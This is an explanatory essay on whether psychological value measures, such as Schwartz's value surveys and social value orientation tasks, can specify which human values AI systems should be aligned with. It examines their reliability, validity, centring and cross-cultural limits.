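# Using psychology's value questionnaires to decide which human values AI should follow

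## The proposal and the steps it rests on

*AI Alignment*, a survey by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), defines AI alignment as research that tries to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. This definition doesn't specify which values, or whose. For more than fifty years, psychologists have measured what people value, using questionnaires and tasks in which people divide money between themselves and someone else. Some alignment researchers now propose using these methods to describe the human values that AI systems should follow. Others already use them to adjust or test language models, the systems behind chatbots.

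### Aligned with which values?

Alignment researchers often divide their problem into technical alignment, which means getting a system to act on a given target, and normative alignment, which means choosing the target. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that research on normative alignment was rarer and mostly stayed at a high conceptual level. Even if developers could make a model follow any target, they would still have to choose one, and the people who use the model disagree about what matters.

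Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, list six candidates for the alignment target, the thing an AI system is meant to act in accordance with. If a worker asks an AI system whether to leave a secure job to care for a parent, the system could go by what the worker typed, what the worker meant, the preferences revealed by the worker's past behaviour, what the worker would want if rational and well informed, what is objectively best for the worker, or values. They favour values because the other candidates have known defects. For instance, people prefer some things that harm them, and something can be in a person's interest without that person having any right to it. But they concede that someone has to specify the values, and someone has to decide who does the specifying. A questionnaire given to a broad sample of people appears to solve both problems.

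Most alignment research does not say what it means by values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences in their place. Yet 90% treated values as measurable, and 91% named no specific group of people whose values the AI should follow. The sample skews the figure on preferences, because the team drew it from papers that cite four well-known works, most of them about training models on human preferences. The annotators also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value. These problems are reasons to distrust the exact percentages, but they give little reason to doubt the overall pattern.

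### Values and what people confuse with them

The worker's question involves at least five different things that alignment papers tend to run together.

A value is the broadest of them. Shen and colleagues follow the psychologist Shalom Schwartz in defining a value as a belief about a desirable end state or way of acting. The belief holds across situations and guides how people choose and judge. The worker may value security, which favors keeping the job, and benevolence, meaning the welfare of people close to them, which favors the parent. Most people value both to some degree but differ in value priority, which is the importance of one value relative to a person's other values. Conflicts between values are common. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) sampled 10,000 opening requests from a collection of real chatbot conversations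 and found a tension between values in 25% of the requests for personal advice.

A preference ranks particular options. The worker might prefer six months of unpaid leave to resigning, and so might a colleague with the opposite priorities. One might prefer leave because it protects the job, and the other because it frees time for the parent. A preference alone therefore isn't enough to identify the value behind it, which is a problem for the 82% of papers that treat preferences and values as the same thing.

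An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular thing, such as the worker's dislike of nursing homes. A norm is a group's expectation of its members. For example, the worker's relatives may expect an unmarried child to take over the care, and the worker may comply but resent it.

A moral principle, finally, is a claim about what people ought to do, such as that adult children owe care to parents who cannot look after themselves. Such a claim may be right or wrong regardless of how many people accept it. The word "values" causes confusion here. Shen and colleagues describe alignment with human values as AI systems doing what people morally ought to do, as individuals or society define it, and then take their list of values from Schwartz. But Poole and Jahanbakhsh point out that no value in Schwartz's framework is inherently good or bad. The list includes power and pleasure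 alongside benevolence because people pursue all three.

### What a value scale measures

Nobody can observe a value directly, and *AI and My Values* (2026) lists this as one obstacle to aligning AI with individuals. Psychologists therefore treat each value as a latent construct, which is a quantity they infer from what they can observe, here people's answers. A self-report scale is a set of questions on which people describe themselves, with several questions for each construct. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used a scale with 57 short descriptions of a person. Their 959 American respondents rated how similar each described person was to themselves, from 1 to 6. Each of 19 values has three descriptions, and the raw score for a value is the average of its three ratings. A value profile is the full list of one respondent's scores.

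Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from chance. In the classical theory of tests, an observed score *X* is the sum of a true score *T* and a random error *E*, and

reliability = Var(*T*) / Var(*X*).

Since researchers never observe *T*, they estimate reliability by having the same people answer twice or by checking whether answers to questions about the same construct correlate. Adding questions raises reliability because chance errors partly cancel. If *k* equally good questions correlate with one another at *r*, the reliability of their average is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). If *r* is 0.4, for example, one question has a reliability of 0.40, three have 0.67 and ten have 0.87. A three-question score for one worker's benevolence is fairly imprecise. The average over thousands of respondents is much more precise because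 random errors also cancel across people, so a scale may describe a population well even when it is a poor basis for advising one of its members.

Validity concerns whether a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. A worker who always answers the way a devoted child should will get the same score every time, but the score will reflect self-presentation more than priorities. Validity also depends on how the score is used. In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected a large pool of questions from earlier studies, had experts filter it, and tested the result on 607 users across a range of AI scenarios. The remaining 13 questions reliably measure how far users perceive an AI system as understanding their values and acting on them. The scale is therefore suitable for studying users' impressions, but poor for deciding whether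 a system actually acts on their values, since a flattering system might score well. The proposal to align AI with survey scores raises the same issue more broadly. Psychologists designed and tested value questionnaires to describe people, so using them to align AI requires separate evidence of validity.

### How the instruments reached alignment research

The American psychologist Milton Rokeach published the best-known early value survey in 1973. Respondents ranked eighteen end states, such as freedom and family security, and eighteen ways of behaving, such as being honest or obedient. Starting in the 1980s, Schwartz built on this work. He asked people to rate values instead of ranking them, and tested across many countries whether people distinguish the same broad values. Schwartz has had far more influence on AI than Rokeach. McKinlay and colleagues found that most of the papers they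 reviewed based their understanding of values on Schwartz, and only a minority drew on Rokeach or other scholars. They attribute this to the strong empirical support for Schwartz's theory and to its structure, which is convenient for programmers to implement. They add that alignment researchers have hardly explored the alternatives.

In *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) made an early call for alignment researchers to check the psychology they rely on. They assumed that an AI system should learn what people value by watching what they do, and reasoned that a system that began with a roughly correct picture of human values would need fewer examples and do less damage while learning. That picture had to come from psychology and neuroscience, but replication projects had just shown that many findings in several fields did not hold up. So they proposed a systematic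 effort to find the results on which the rest depend and to repeat those studies before anyone designed AI around them. They had brain science and emotion research in mind, and a follow-up, *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018), raised the possibility that human values rest on emotions. The 2017 paper did not discuss value questionnaires, but its demand for replication applies to them too.

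The instruments themselves came into use with large language models. *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) adapted a standard task for measuring social value orientation (SVO), the weight a person gives to another's outcome relative to their own, for use with language models. An early version of the survey by Ji and colleagues listed SVO and a test built on the Schwartz Value Survey among the methods for evaluating a model's values, but a later version dropped the paragraph. Ji and colleagues begin their discussion of evaluation methods by assuming that someone has already found the right values, so the methods they list are for checking whether a model matches those values, a more modest job than determining what the values should be.

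By 2025 researchers were giving Schwartz's theory a larger role. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) describes it as a comprehensive and widely recognised framework for the whole problem of value alignment. The paper also criticises research that treats values as static or singular.

### The argument in six steps

Written out in full, the case for letting value scales characterise the alignment target runs as follows.

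1. *People everywhere recognise a common set of values.* Otherwise a questionnaire built around one list would miss what some populations care about. Shen and colleagues chose Schwartz's theory largely because they consider its dimensions universal.
2. *Researchers can compare scores across people and cultures.* A rating of 5 for tradition has to mean the same thing in Lagos as in Oslo. Some people tick high numbers whatever the question, and they should not come out as valuing everything more.
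3. *Scores indicate what people would endorse in particular cases.* A high score for benevolence has to tell developers something about whether the worker would approve of resigning. There is some reason for doubt. In *ValueCompass* (2024), researchers studied four real-world scenarios in seven countries and found that people's value preferences varied significantly with both.
4. *What people value in their own lives indicates what they want from AI.* Shen and colleagues had to add a category to Schwartz's theory, "Desired Values for AI Tools", to hold qualities such as usability that people expect of a machine. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) goes further and suggests that the right values for an AI system may differ from human ones.
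5. *Developers can build a profile into a model and check the result.*
6. *That people hold a value is a reason for AI to follow it.*

Steps 3 and 4 are easy to confuse. If the worker ranks benevolence first and, after some thought, would resign, the score has predicted the choice, as step 3 requires. But the same worker may want the AI system to set out the loss of income and pension coldly and completely, because everyone else in the family is talking about love and duty. In that case step 4 fails, and a system that leaned towards benevolence would give the worker the wrong kind of help.

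Step 6 differs in kind from the other five because studies can support or undermine a claim about how people answer, choose or react to a model, but they cannot by themselves show that a widely held value deserves to guide anything. McKinlay and colleagues mention duelling, once the accepted response to an insult to a man's honour. A careful survey at the time might have correctly found that these men ranked honour near the top of their values, but that would have been a weak argument for helping them duel.

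### Three uses of a value scale

Only the argument's most ambitious conclusion needs all six steps. Researchers use value scales in three ways, and if a step fails, that may rule out one use but not another.

| Step | Choosing one common target | Representing differences between people | Auditing a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Common set of values | Needed | The list must cover this user's values | Needed |
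| 2. Comparable scores | Needed across cultures | Needed mainly within one person's profile | Needed between people and models |
| 3. Scores and particular cases | Needed | Needed | Needed only to predict behaviour from scores |
| 4. Own life and AI | Needed | Needed | Not needed to report a gap |
| 5. Building in and checking | Both | Both | Checking only |
| 6. A reason to follow the value | Needed for everyone affected | Needed for one user's decisions | Not needed to report a gap |

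Choosing one common target means giving a model the same priorities for every user. One approach, described by Ji and colleagues, is to look for the broadest overlap of values across cultures. The worker would then get advice that weighs security against benevolence as people in general do, however the worker ranks them.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh pursue the second use. They selected 152 sharply different profiles from their survey and tried to make a model's advice reflect the priorities of each. This avoids the hardest comparisons between cultures, because it relies on how each user ranks values relative to their own average. It also makes step 6 easier, because the decision is the worker's, so the worker's priorities have an obvious claim to guide the advice. But the decision also affects the parent. The study's prompts name relevant values that the user ranks low, as well as those the user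 ranks high, so that the model gives the low-ranked ones less weight. If a worker scores low on benevolence, the model could therefore play down the parent's welfare.

An auditor measures how far a model's values are from people's and need not change the model. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models. They placed the answers in a space of Schwartz's ten values, together with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey. Most of the models were farther from their nearest country than any two countries were from each other. A developer who wants a model to mirror humanity would call that distance a defect. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to training that deliberately makes models stable and controllable tools, and a developer with that aim might accept it. Because the measurement is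 compatible with both views, anyone who calls the distance a defect still has to defend steps 4 and 6.

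## Value priorities and the questionnaires that measure them

Alignment researchers rely mainly on Schwartz, so the values they consider for AI systems usually come from one theory and a small family of questionnaires. The first two steps of the argument depend on how well the theory and questionnaires work.

### Ten values from three requirements

*Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) defines values as desirable goals that vary in importance and serve as guiding principles across situations. Security and independence meet this definition. Thirst does not, because it is a bodily need, and nor does a liking for blue ties, because it concerns only one kind of object.

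Countless goals would qualify as values, so Schwartz needed a principle for sorting them. Rokeach had collected values from books and from interviews in Michigan, then cut the list until the remaining values overlapped as little as possible. Schwartz instead began with three requirements that every person and society has to cope with. People have biological needs, they have to coordinate with others, and their groups have to function smoothly and survive. To deal with these requirements together, people have to talk about them, so they turn them into named goals.

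Schwartz derived ten values from the needs of people as biological organisms, the needs of social interaction, and the needs of groups. Conformity, for example, reflects the last two. People who act on every impulse hurt each other, which disrupts their dealings and weakens the group, so every society has reason to value restraint. Self-direction comes from the organism's need for mastery and the need for some independence in dealing with others.

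| Value | Central goal | Requirements behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Organism, interaction |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Organism |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Organism |
| Achievement | Personal success by society's standards | Interaction, group |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Interaction, group |
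| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | All three |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would harm others or break social expectations | Interaction, group |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Group |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people with whom one has frequent contact | All three |
| Universalism | Understanding and protection of all people and of nature | Organism, group |

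Universalism has the least obvious derivation. Schwartz suggests that it emerges when people encounter outsiders, realise that groups depend on one another and notice that natural resources are scarce. These conditions now exist in almost all societies, but they result from history as much as from human nature.

The derivation gives a reason to expect people everywhere to recognise the ten values, as the first step of the argument requires. However, another psychologist could have divided the same needs into eight or fifteen values, so the list also needs support from how respondents answer the questionnaires.

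### The value circle

Pursuing one value often gets in the way of another. Someone who works every weekend for a promotion has less time to help friends, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. Someone who keeps their grandparents' customs has to turn down some new experiences, so tradition conflicts with stimulation. Other values are compatible, as when helping one's family is also a way of meeting its expectations.

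Schwartz arranged the ten values in a circle so that neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. The order is self-direction, universalism, benevolence, conformity, security, power, achievement, hedonism and stimulation. Tradition shares a segment with conformity because both involve subordinating oneself to others' expectations, but it lies farther from the centre. Two axes summarise the oppositions: openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) versus conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (power and achievement) versus self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement.

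If the circle is right, an attitude's correlations with the values should fall steadily in both directions from the value with the highest correlation. Schwartz reports a study that compared the values of 151 Jewish schoolteachers in Israel with their readiness for social contact with Arabs. The correlation was highest for universalism, at 0.40. In one direction around the circle, it fell to 0.32 for self-direction, about 0.1 for stimulation, hedonism and achievement, 0.05 for power and −0.31 for security. In the other direction, it fell to 0.13 for benevolence, −0.19 for conformity and −0.41 for tradition, the lowest correlation.

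The circle describes how values tend to relate across many people and choices, so it can mislead about a single decision. The worker who might leave a secure job to care for a parent has to weigh security against benevolence, which are separated on the circle only by conformity and tradition. An AI system that looked for conflicts only between opposite values would miss this one.

### From ten values to nineteen

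Neighbouring values blend into each other, so the borders between them are a matter of convenience. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) redrew these borders in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* because ten values had proved too coarse for some purposes. For example, a single security score hides the difference between valuing a stable society and valuing one's own safety. In Italy, Spain and Germany, people who valued a stable society tended to think that immigration had bad consequences, while the importance people gave to their own safety made no difference.

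They split six of the ten values:

- self-direction into thought and action
- power into dominance over people and control of resources
- security into personal and societal
- conformity into obeying rules and not upsetting people
- benevolence into caring and dependability
- universalism into concern for all people, protection of nature and tolerance

Stimulation, hedonism, achievement and tradition remained single values. Two new values, humility and face (protecting one's public image), lie on the borders between larger groups. This brings the total to 19. Researchers can add neighbouring scores to recover the ten values or the four ends of the axes.

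A developer using these scores has to choose how finely to divide the values. Someone who cares a great deal about nature and very little about tolerance gets a middling score for universalism on the ten-value version. A model that relied on this score would underestimate how much the person cares about nature and overestimate how much they care about tolerance.

### How researchers test the circle

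Researchers infer which values conflict by looking at how people's ratings vary together, not by asking respondents directly. In the 1994 study, Schwartz analysed each of 97 samples from 44 countries. The samples contained 25,863 people, many of them schoolteachers or university students, who had each rated 56 specific values such as obedience or an exciting life.

1. Compute the correlation between every pair of items, which makes 1,540 correlations. People who give a high rating to an exciting life also tend to give one to a varied life, so these two items correlate strongly.
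2. Place the 56 items as points on a flat map, so that stronger correlations become shorter distances. Only the order has to match. If items A and B correlate more strongly than C and D, then A and B should lie closer together. A computer moves the points until the misfit is as small as possible. This technique is called multidimensional scaling.
3. Draw boundaries on the map around the items for each value. A region confirms a value if Schwartz had linked at least 70% of its items to that value in advance.
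4. Count how many swaps of neighbouring regions it takes to turn the observed order into the theoretical one.

The two axes appeared in almost all of the 97 samples, with openness opposing conservation in 96 and self-enhancement opposing self-transcendence in 94. The ten values were less distinct. All ten had their own regions in only 29% of samples, although in 84% every value had either its own region or one that it shared with a neighbour. Ten samples matched the theoretical order exactly. The median sample needed 1.7 swaps to match it, and all but one needed fewer than seven, which would happen less than one time in twenty with a random order. Schwartz concluded that the precise order is not universal. The 2012 study by Schwartz and colleagues supports this, because benevolence and universalism were in the reverse of their theoretical order in all 15 of its samples.

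Researchers have room for judgement when they draw the boundaries, and they know what the theory predicts. The 2012 study therefore added confirmatory factor analysis, which calculates how well a grouping of items chosen in advance fits the data. The 19 values fitted acceptably, but only after the team dropped nine of the 57 items and moved another to a different value. The respondents were mostly well educated and from fairly rich countries, and the 1994 study covered only literate societies.

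The maps also help show whether the list is complete. In 19 of the 1994 samples, local researchers added values that they thought were missing. Almost all of these landed among the items of an existing value, as chastity did with tradition. The exception was a group of four values about good citizenship, which formed their own region among Polish teachers. Schwartz had also considered an eleventh value, spirituality, which covers inner harmony and meaning in life. He left it out because it formed a distinct region in only 42% of samples. That is sensible for a list meant to apply everywhere, but many groups appear to treat spirituality as a separate value, and a profile of ten scores doesn't include a score for it.

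The circle shows which values vary together across the people in a sample, not how important each value is on average. Two countries can have the same circle even if most people in one rank tradition near the top and most people in the other rank it near the bottom. Evidence for the circle therefore supports a common vocabulary of values, but a developer who wants common priorities needs further evidence.

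### The questionnaires

The Schwartz Value Survey presents two lists of abstract values, 30 as nouns and 26 or 27 as adjectives, each with a short explanation in brackets. The original had 56 items, and *Basic Human Values* reports that a revision dropped one and added two. Respondents rate each item as a guiding principle in their own life, on a scale from 7 (of supreme importance) through 3 (important) to 0 (not important), with −1 for values they oppose. Before rating each list, they pick their most and least important values to anchor their other ratings. The score for a value is the average rating of its items, but scoring uses only the 46 items whose meanings are stable enough across countries.

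This survey assumes that people can think about their values in the abstract, and respondents with little schooling found this difficult. The Portrait Values Questionnaire avoids the problem by never mentioning values. It describes people of the respondent's gender and asks how much each is like the respondent, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Schwartz reports in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* that the designers simplified the wording until eleven-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item.

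The questionnaire comes in three main lengths. The 40-item version describes each person in two sentences. The 21-item version, which Schwartz proposed for the European Social Survey, has three descriptions for universalism and two for every other value. The 57-item version, which Poole and Jahanbakhsh used to build their profiles, covers the 19 values in one-sentence descriptions. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) compares all four instruments.

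| Instrument | An item, paraphrased | Time needed | Average reliability of the ten scores | Samples with all ten values distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Survey, 56 or 57 items | Equality, meaning the same opportunities for everyone | 10–20 minutes | 0.61 | 30% |
| Portraits, 40 items | Someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things | 4–8 minutes | 0.64 | 44% |
| Portraits, 21 items | Someone who takes risks and hopes for an exciting life | 2–5 minutes | 0.57 | 79% |
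| Portraits, 57 items | Someone who keeps to the rules even if nobody would notice | 4–8 minutes | 0.77 | 80% |

The 21-item version looks better in the last column than it should because its data came from European samples of more than 1,000 people, which produce clearer maps. Most samples for the other instruments had 150 to 300 people and included poorer countries. The 21-item version's reliability is low partly because Schwartz deliberately chose items that cover different sides of a value, such as wealth and authority for power. Such items correlate less than near-repetitions would. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) analysed answers from 53,472 people and found that the 57-item version measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the great majority of groups. The European Social Survey has replaced its own version with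 one that has 20 shorter and simpler items, described in *Revision and cross-cultural adaptation of the Human Values Scale for self-completion modes* (2025).

The two questionnaires give much more similar results for groups than for individuals. When Israeli students completed both the Value Survey and a version of the portraits, the average importance of the ten values correlated at 0.95 between the two. Across individual students, the correlation between scores for the same value ranged from 0.44 for conformity to 0.70 for stimulation. Random error in short scales explains some of this gap, but a chatbot personalised with one questionnaire could still give the same user noticeably different advice from one personalised with the other.

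GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends reversing the answers to the 21 items in the European data before scoring, so that higher numbers mean greater importance. If programmers skipped this step when it was needed, their model would rank people's values in reverse order.

### Centring

In the Value Survey, more than 80% of the correlations between items are typically positive, even though many values conflict according to the theory. Schwartz attributes this to some people rating values as more important overall than other people do, which hides the conflicts.

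The usual remedy is centring. If *r* is a respondent's raw score for one value and *m* is the average of that respondent's ratings of all the items on the scale, the centred score is

*c* = *r* − *m*.

Suppose that two workers complete a portrait questionnaire that covers only four values, with the same number of items for each.

| Value | Worker A, raw | Worker A, centred | Worker B, raw | Worker B, centred |
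|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 6 | +1.5 | 4 | +1.5 |
| Security | 5 | +0.5 | 3 | +0.5 |
| Tradition | 4 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Power | 3 | −1.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Average | 4.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

On the raw scores, A appears to value everything more than B does, and to value power as much as B values security. After centring, the two profiles are identical. Schwartz argues that centred scores are the right ones to compare because behaviour depends on trade-offs between values. Both workers put benevolence first and security second, so advice about the sick parent should probably weigh benevolence against security in the same way for each of them.

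Centring has a drawback, however, because the centred scores in each profile add up to zero, so one can rise only if another falls. Suppose that a year later B has grown closer to the parent and now rates benevolence 6, with the other ratings unchanged. B's average rises from 2.5 to 3, and the centred score for security drops from +0.5 to 0. B appears to care less about security despite giving the same answers about it. The same arithmetic pushes correlations down. If ten centred scores vary equally, the average correlation between them has to be −1/9, or about −0.11, even if no two values conflict. This objection doesn't apply to the maps in the 1994 study, because Schwartz drew them from uncentred ratings.

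Centring also removes information about how strongly a person holds each value in absolute terms. Someone who answers 6 to every item gets the same profile of zeros as someone who answers 1 to every item. On the Value Survey, a centred power score of −3 could belong to someone with an average rating of 6 who considers power important (a raw 3), or to someone with an average of 2 who is opposed to it (a raw −1). An AI system that helped both of them gain control over their colleagues would be acting on a value that the second person rejects.

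Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, question whether a person's average rating reflects only how they use the scale. Someone who gives high ratings may be more guided by values, and Borg and Bardi show that the average can be meaningful in itself. In five samples, centring removed almost exactly the strongest single pattern in the data, which accounted for 27% to 46% of the variation in people's scores. When an AI system has to choose between a user's values, the centred profile is the better guide. To judge whether a user would find something unacceptable, the system also needs the raw ratings.

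### What other instruments measure

Rokeach's survey produces relative scores from the start because respondents rank the values. Someone who considers freedom and equality equally important has to put one above the other, and nobody can reject a value outright. Schwartz also criticises the survey for leaving out important values, including tradition and power.

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart asked people about their society instead of themselves. In the short version of his questionnaire, respondents choose the most important aims for their country from a list that includes fighting rising prices and giving people more say in government decisions. Inglehart and Christian Welzel later used the World Values Survey to place countries on two axes, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression. Many of the questions used for these axes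 concern what the first section called attitudes, such as whether divorce can be justified. Answers about a country also depend on current events. In Israel, people who valued conformity, security and tradition most strongly supported giving the public more say, perhaps because they opposed the government's actions at the time.

The Inglehart and Welzel measures cannot replace Schwartz's. Beckers, Siegers and Kuntz gave all three to 762 members of a German online panel (*Congruence and Performance of Value Concepts in Social Research*, 2012). People who scored high on the Inglehart and Welzel measures tended to score higher on universalism and self-direction and lower on security and tradition, but no correlation exceeded 0.4.

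Geert Hofstede's dimensions, such as individualism and power distance (how far people accept unequal power), describe national cultures. Hofstede derived them from surveys that asked IBM employees mostly about work. They do not distinguish one person from another, so a developer could use them to adapt a product to a country but not to a user. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, by Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, measures how much care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity matter to people when they judge right and wrong. It therefore does not measure ambitions or pleasures that people pursue without considering them moral.

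Omissions from a questionnaire matter when someone treats its scores as a target for AI. Suppose the worker has a bad back, and lifting the parent every day would make it worse. The Schwartz Value Survey asks about being healthy but does not count the answer towards any score, because respondents in different countries relate health to different values. This exclusion keeps scores comparable across cultures, but it removes something that people in all of them have reason to value. Schwartz and colleagues found the item far from the other security items in 45% of 255 samples, and suggested that health may be a separate value whose meaning varies between cultures. The 40-item portraits include health as one of five security items, but the 21-item version and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire do not ask about it. An AI system that followed only a profile from the Value Survey, the 21-item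 portraits or the Moral Foundations Questionnaire would have no score for health, however much the worker cared about it.

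## Social value orientation: how much weight people give to others

Someone can give benevolence the highest rating on a questionnaire, which costs them nothing, and still keep all the money when there is some to share. Tasks that measure social value orientation (SVO) therefore ask people to divide money or points between themselves and another person. These tasks test generosity best when researchers pay out some of the choices, but most studies use imaginary points.

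### A trade-off rate

Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, treat SVO as a weight. If *x* is a person's own payoff and *y* is the other person's, the person chooses as if to maximise

*u* = *x* + *αy*.

Someone with an *α* of 0.5 gives up one dollar whenever doing so gives the other person more than two. Someone with an *α* of 0 ignores the other person's payoff, and someone with a negative *α* would pay to leave the other person with less. The formula doesn't fit people who want equal shares, because they give less weight to the other person once that person has more than they do.

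SVO is the rate at which people trade their own gain for someone else's. Researchers infer it from choices, while people rate basic values directly as principles. SVO doesn't include people's reasons for sharing, so one person may share half out of compassion and another out of a belief in equal treatment. SVO tasks also usually involve an anonymous stranger, whereas benevolence in Schwartz's theory concerns people one knows. The worker who might leave a job to care for a parent could score high on benevolence and still keep most of the money when dividing it with a stranger.

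SVO and Schwartz's values are only weakly related. American students who choose to share give more importance to universalism, benevolence and conformity than other students do, and less to power, achievement and hedonism. But SVO accounts for only about 1% to 4% of the variation in these scores. A developer therefore can't use a user's value profile to work out how the user would divide money, or vice versa.

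### Two ways to measure it

The Triple Dominance Measure has nine questions with three options each. In one of them, reproduced by Liu, Stivers and colleagues (2024), in *Wherefore art thou competitors*, respondents choose between these payoffs:

- 480 points for each person, which is the prosocial option
- 540 for oneself and 280 for the other, which is individualistic because it brings the most for oneself
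- 480 for oneself and 80 for the other, which is competitive because it creates the biggest lead

Respondents who choose the same kind of option at least six times receive that label. The rest remain unclassified.

Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, introduced the Slider Measure to replace such labels with a continuous score. They started from four ideal choices, written as points for oneself and for the other: altruistic (50, 100), prosocial (85, 85), individualistic (100, 50) and competitive (85, 15). Six lines connect these four points, and each line became one question. Respondents pick the place on the line that they like best, usually from nine options. The score is

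SVO angle = arctan((mean to other − 50) / (mean to self − 50)).

Murphy and colleagues subtract 50 because the four ideal points lie roughly on a circle whose centre is (50, 50).

One respondent might take as much as possible and, when every option pays them the same, choose the one that is best for the other person. Another might always make the two payoffs as equal as the options allow.

| Item | Range of options (self, other) | Maximises own gain | Minimises inequality |
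|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85, 85 to 85, 15 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| 2 | 85, 15 to 100, 50 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 |
| 3 | 50, 100 to 85, 85 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| 4 | 50, 100 to 85, 15 | 85, 15 | 63, 68 |
| 5 | 100, 50 to 50, 100 | 100, 50 | 75, 75 |
| 6 | 100, 50 to 85, 85 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 |
| Mean | | 92.5, 55.8 | 82.2, 74.7 |
| Angle | | arctan(5.8 / 42.5) = 7.8° | arctan(24.7 / 32.2) = 37.5° |

The respondents differ on only three items. The self-interested respondent is generous on item 1 because generosity there costs them nothing. If that respondent had left the other person with 15 instead, the angle would have been −7.8°.

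Murphy and colleagues also calculated the angles that people would score if they followed each orientation perfectly, and set the boundaries between categories halfway between neighbouring angles. For example, the boundary between individualistic and prosocial is midway between 7.82° and 37.09°.

| Category | SVO angle | Angle of a perfectly consistent respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | Above 57.15° | 61.39° |
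| Prosocial | 22.45° to 57.15° | 37.09° to 52.91° |
| Individualistic | −12.04° to 22.45° | −7.82° to 7.82° |
| Competitive | Below −12.04° | −16.26° |

They advise against using the categories except to compare results with older studies. The categories give different labels to people at 22° and 23°, who choose almost identically, and the same label to people at 23° and 57°.

### Equal shares or the largest total

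The table describes people in the prosocial range as maximising the total that the two receive. Someone who minimises inequality scores 37.5°, which is in the same range, so the angle does not distinguish between these motives.

Nine optional items can. On each line, one point gives both people the same amount. One item, for example, runs from 100 for oneself and 50 for the other to 70 and 100. A person who wants equality chooses about 81 each, for a total of 162. A person who wants the largest total chooses 70 and 100, which add up to 170. If *d*₁ is a respondent's average distance from the equal choices and *d*₂ is the average distance from the choices with the largest total, then

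index = *d*₁ / (*d*₁ + *d*₂).

The index is 0 for someone who always equalises and 1 for someone who always maximises the total. Among 79 consistently prosocial respondents, Murphy and colleagues found that 54% were closer to equality and 45% closer to the largest total. Information that users are prosocial would therefore give an AI system little basis for dividing a budget when equal shares meant a smaller total.

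### How stable the angle is

Murphy and colleagues gave the Slider to 46 people twice, a week apart. The two sets of angles correlated at 0.92, and 89% of respondents stayed in the same category, compared with 70% on the Triple Dominance Measure. *Social value orientation modulates fairness processing during social decision-making* reports a correlation of 0.89 after a year, but with only 51 people.

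Larger samples give lower figures. De Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra (2022), in *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure*, followed 495 people from a representative Dutch panel for six months. Correlations between the monthly measurements ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. About 55% of the differences from one month to the next were smaller than one degree, but about 7% were larger than 13.6 degrees, which is enough to move someone from 10°, well inside the individualistic range, into the prosocial range.

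*Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures* (Frei, Wehrli and colleagues, 2025) is the longest follow-up, at four years. It began with 1,009 American online workers, who were paid according to their choices. People's rank order correlated at 0.64 after two years and 0.58 after four, which made the Slider more stable than single economic games but less stable than personality traits such as extraversion. The stable part was whether people took the other person's payoff into account at all. Over four years, the item that sets altruism against competition correlated at 0.55, while the item that separates altruistic from prosocial choices correlated at only 0.24. A developer who stored a user's angle could reasonably treat the user as someone who shares, but would have weaker grounds for deciding how much the user would share.

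The angle also predicts behaviour only modestly. Murphy and colleagues had 100 people complete the Slider and then play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players do better if both cooperate but each gains by betraying the other. The angle correlated with cooperation at 0.24, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation in a task that, like the Slider, involved dividing money with a stranger. This is weak support for step 3 of the argument, which depends on scores indicating what people would endorse in particular cases.

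### Competitors and careless respondents

Liu and colleagues compared the two measures in 8,021 people, mostly students, from 31 countries and regions. The measures gave similar shares of prosocials but different shares of competitors.

| Category | Triple Dominance | Slider |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 53.9% | 55.8% |
| Individualistic | 32.4% | 41.6% |
| Competitive | 13.7% | 2.7% |

The Triple Dominance percentages leave out 1,349 people whose choices were too mixed to classify. Among the remaining 6,672, the measures put 69.6% in the same category, with agreement ranging from 48% in South Africa to 81% in Switzerland. More than a third of the mismatches involved people who counted as competitors only on the Triple Dominance Measure. Most of the other mismatches involved people who counted as prosocial on one measure and individualistic on the other, in roughly equal numbers each way.

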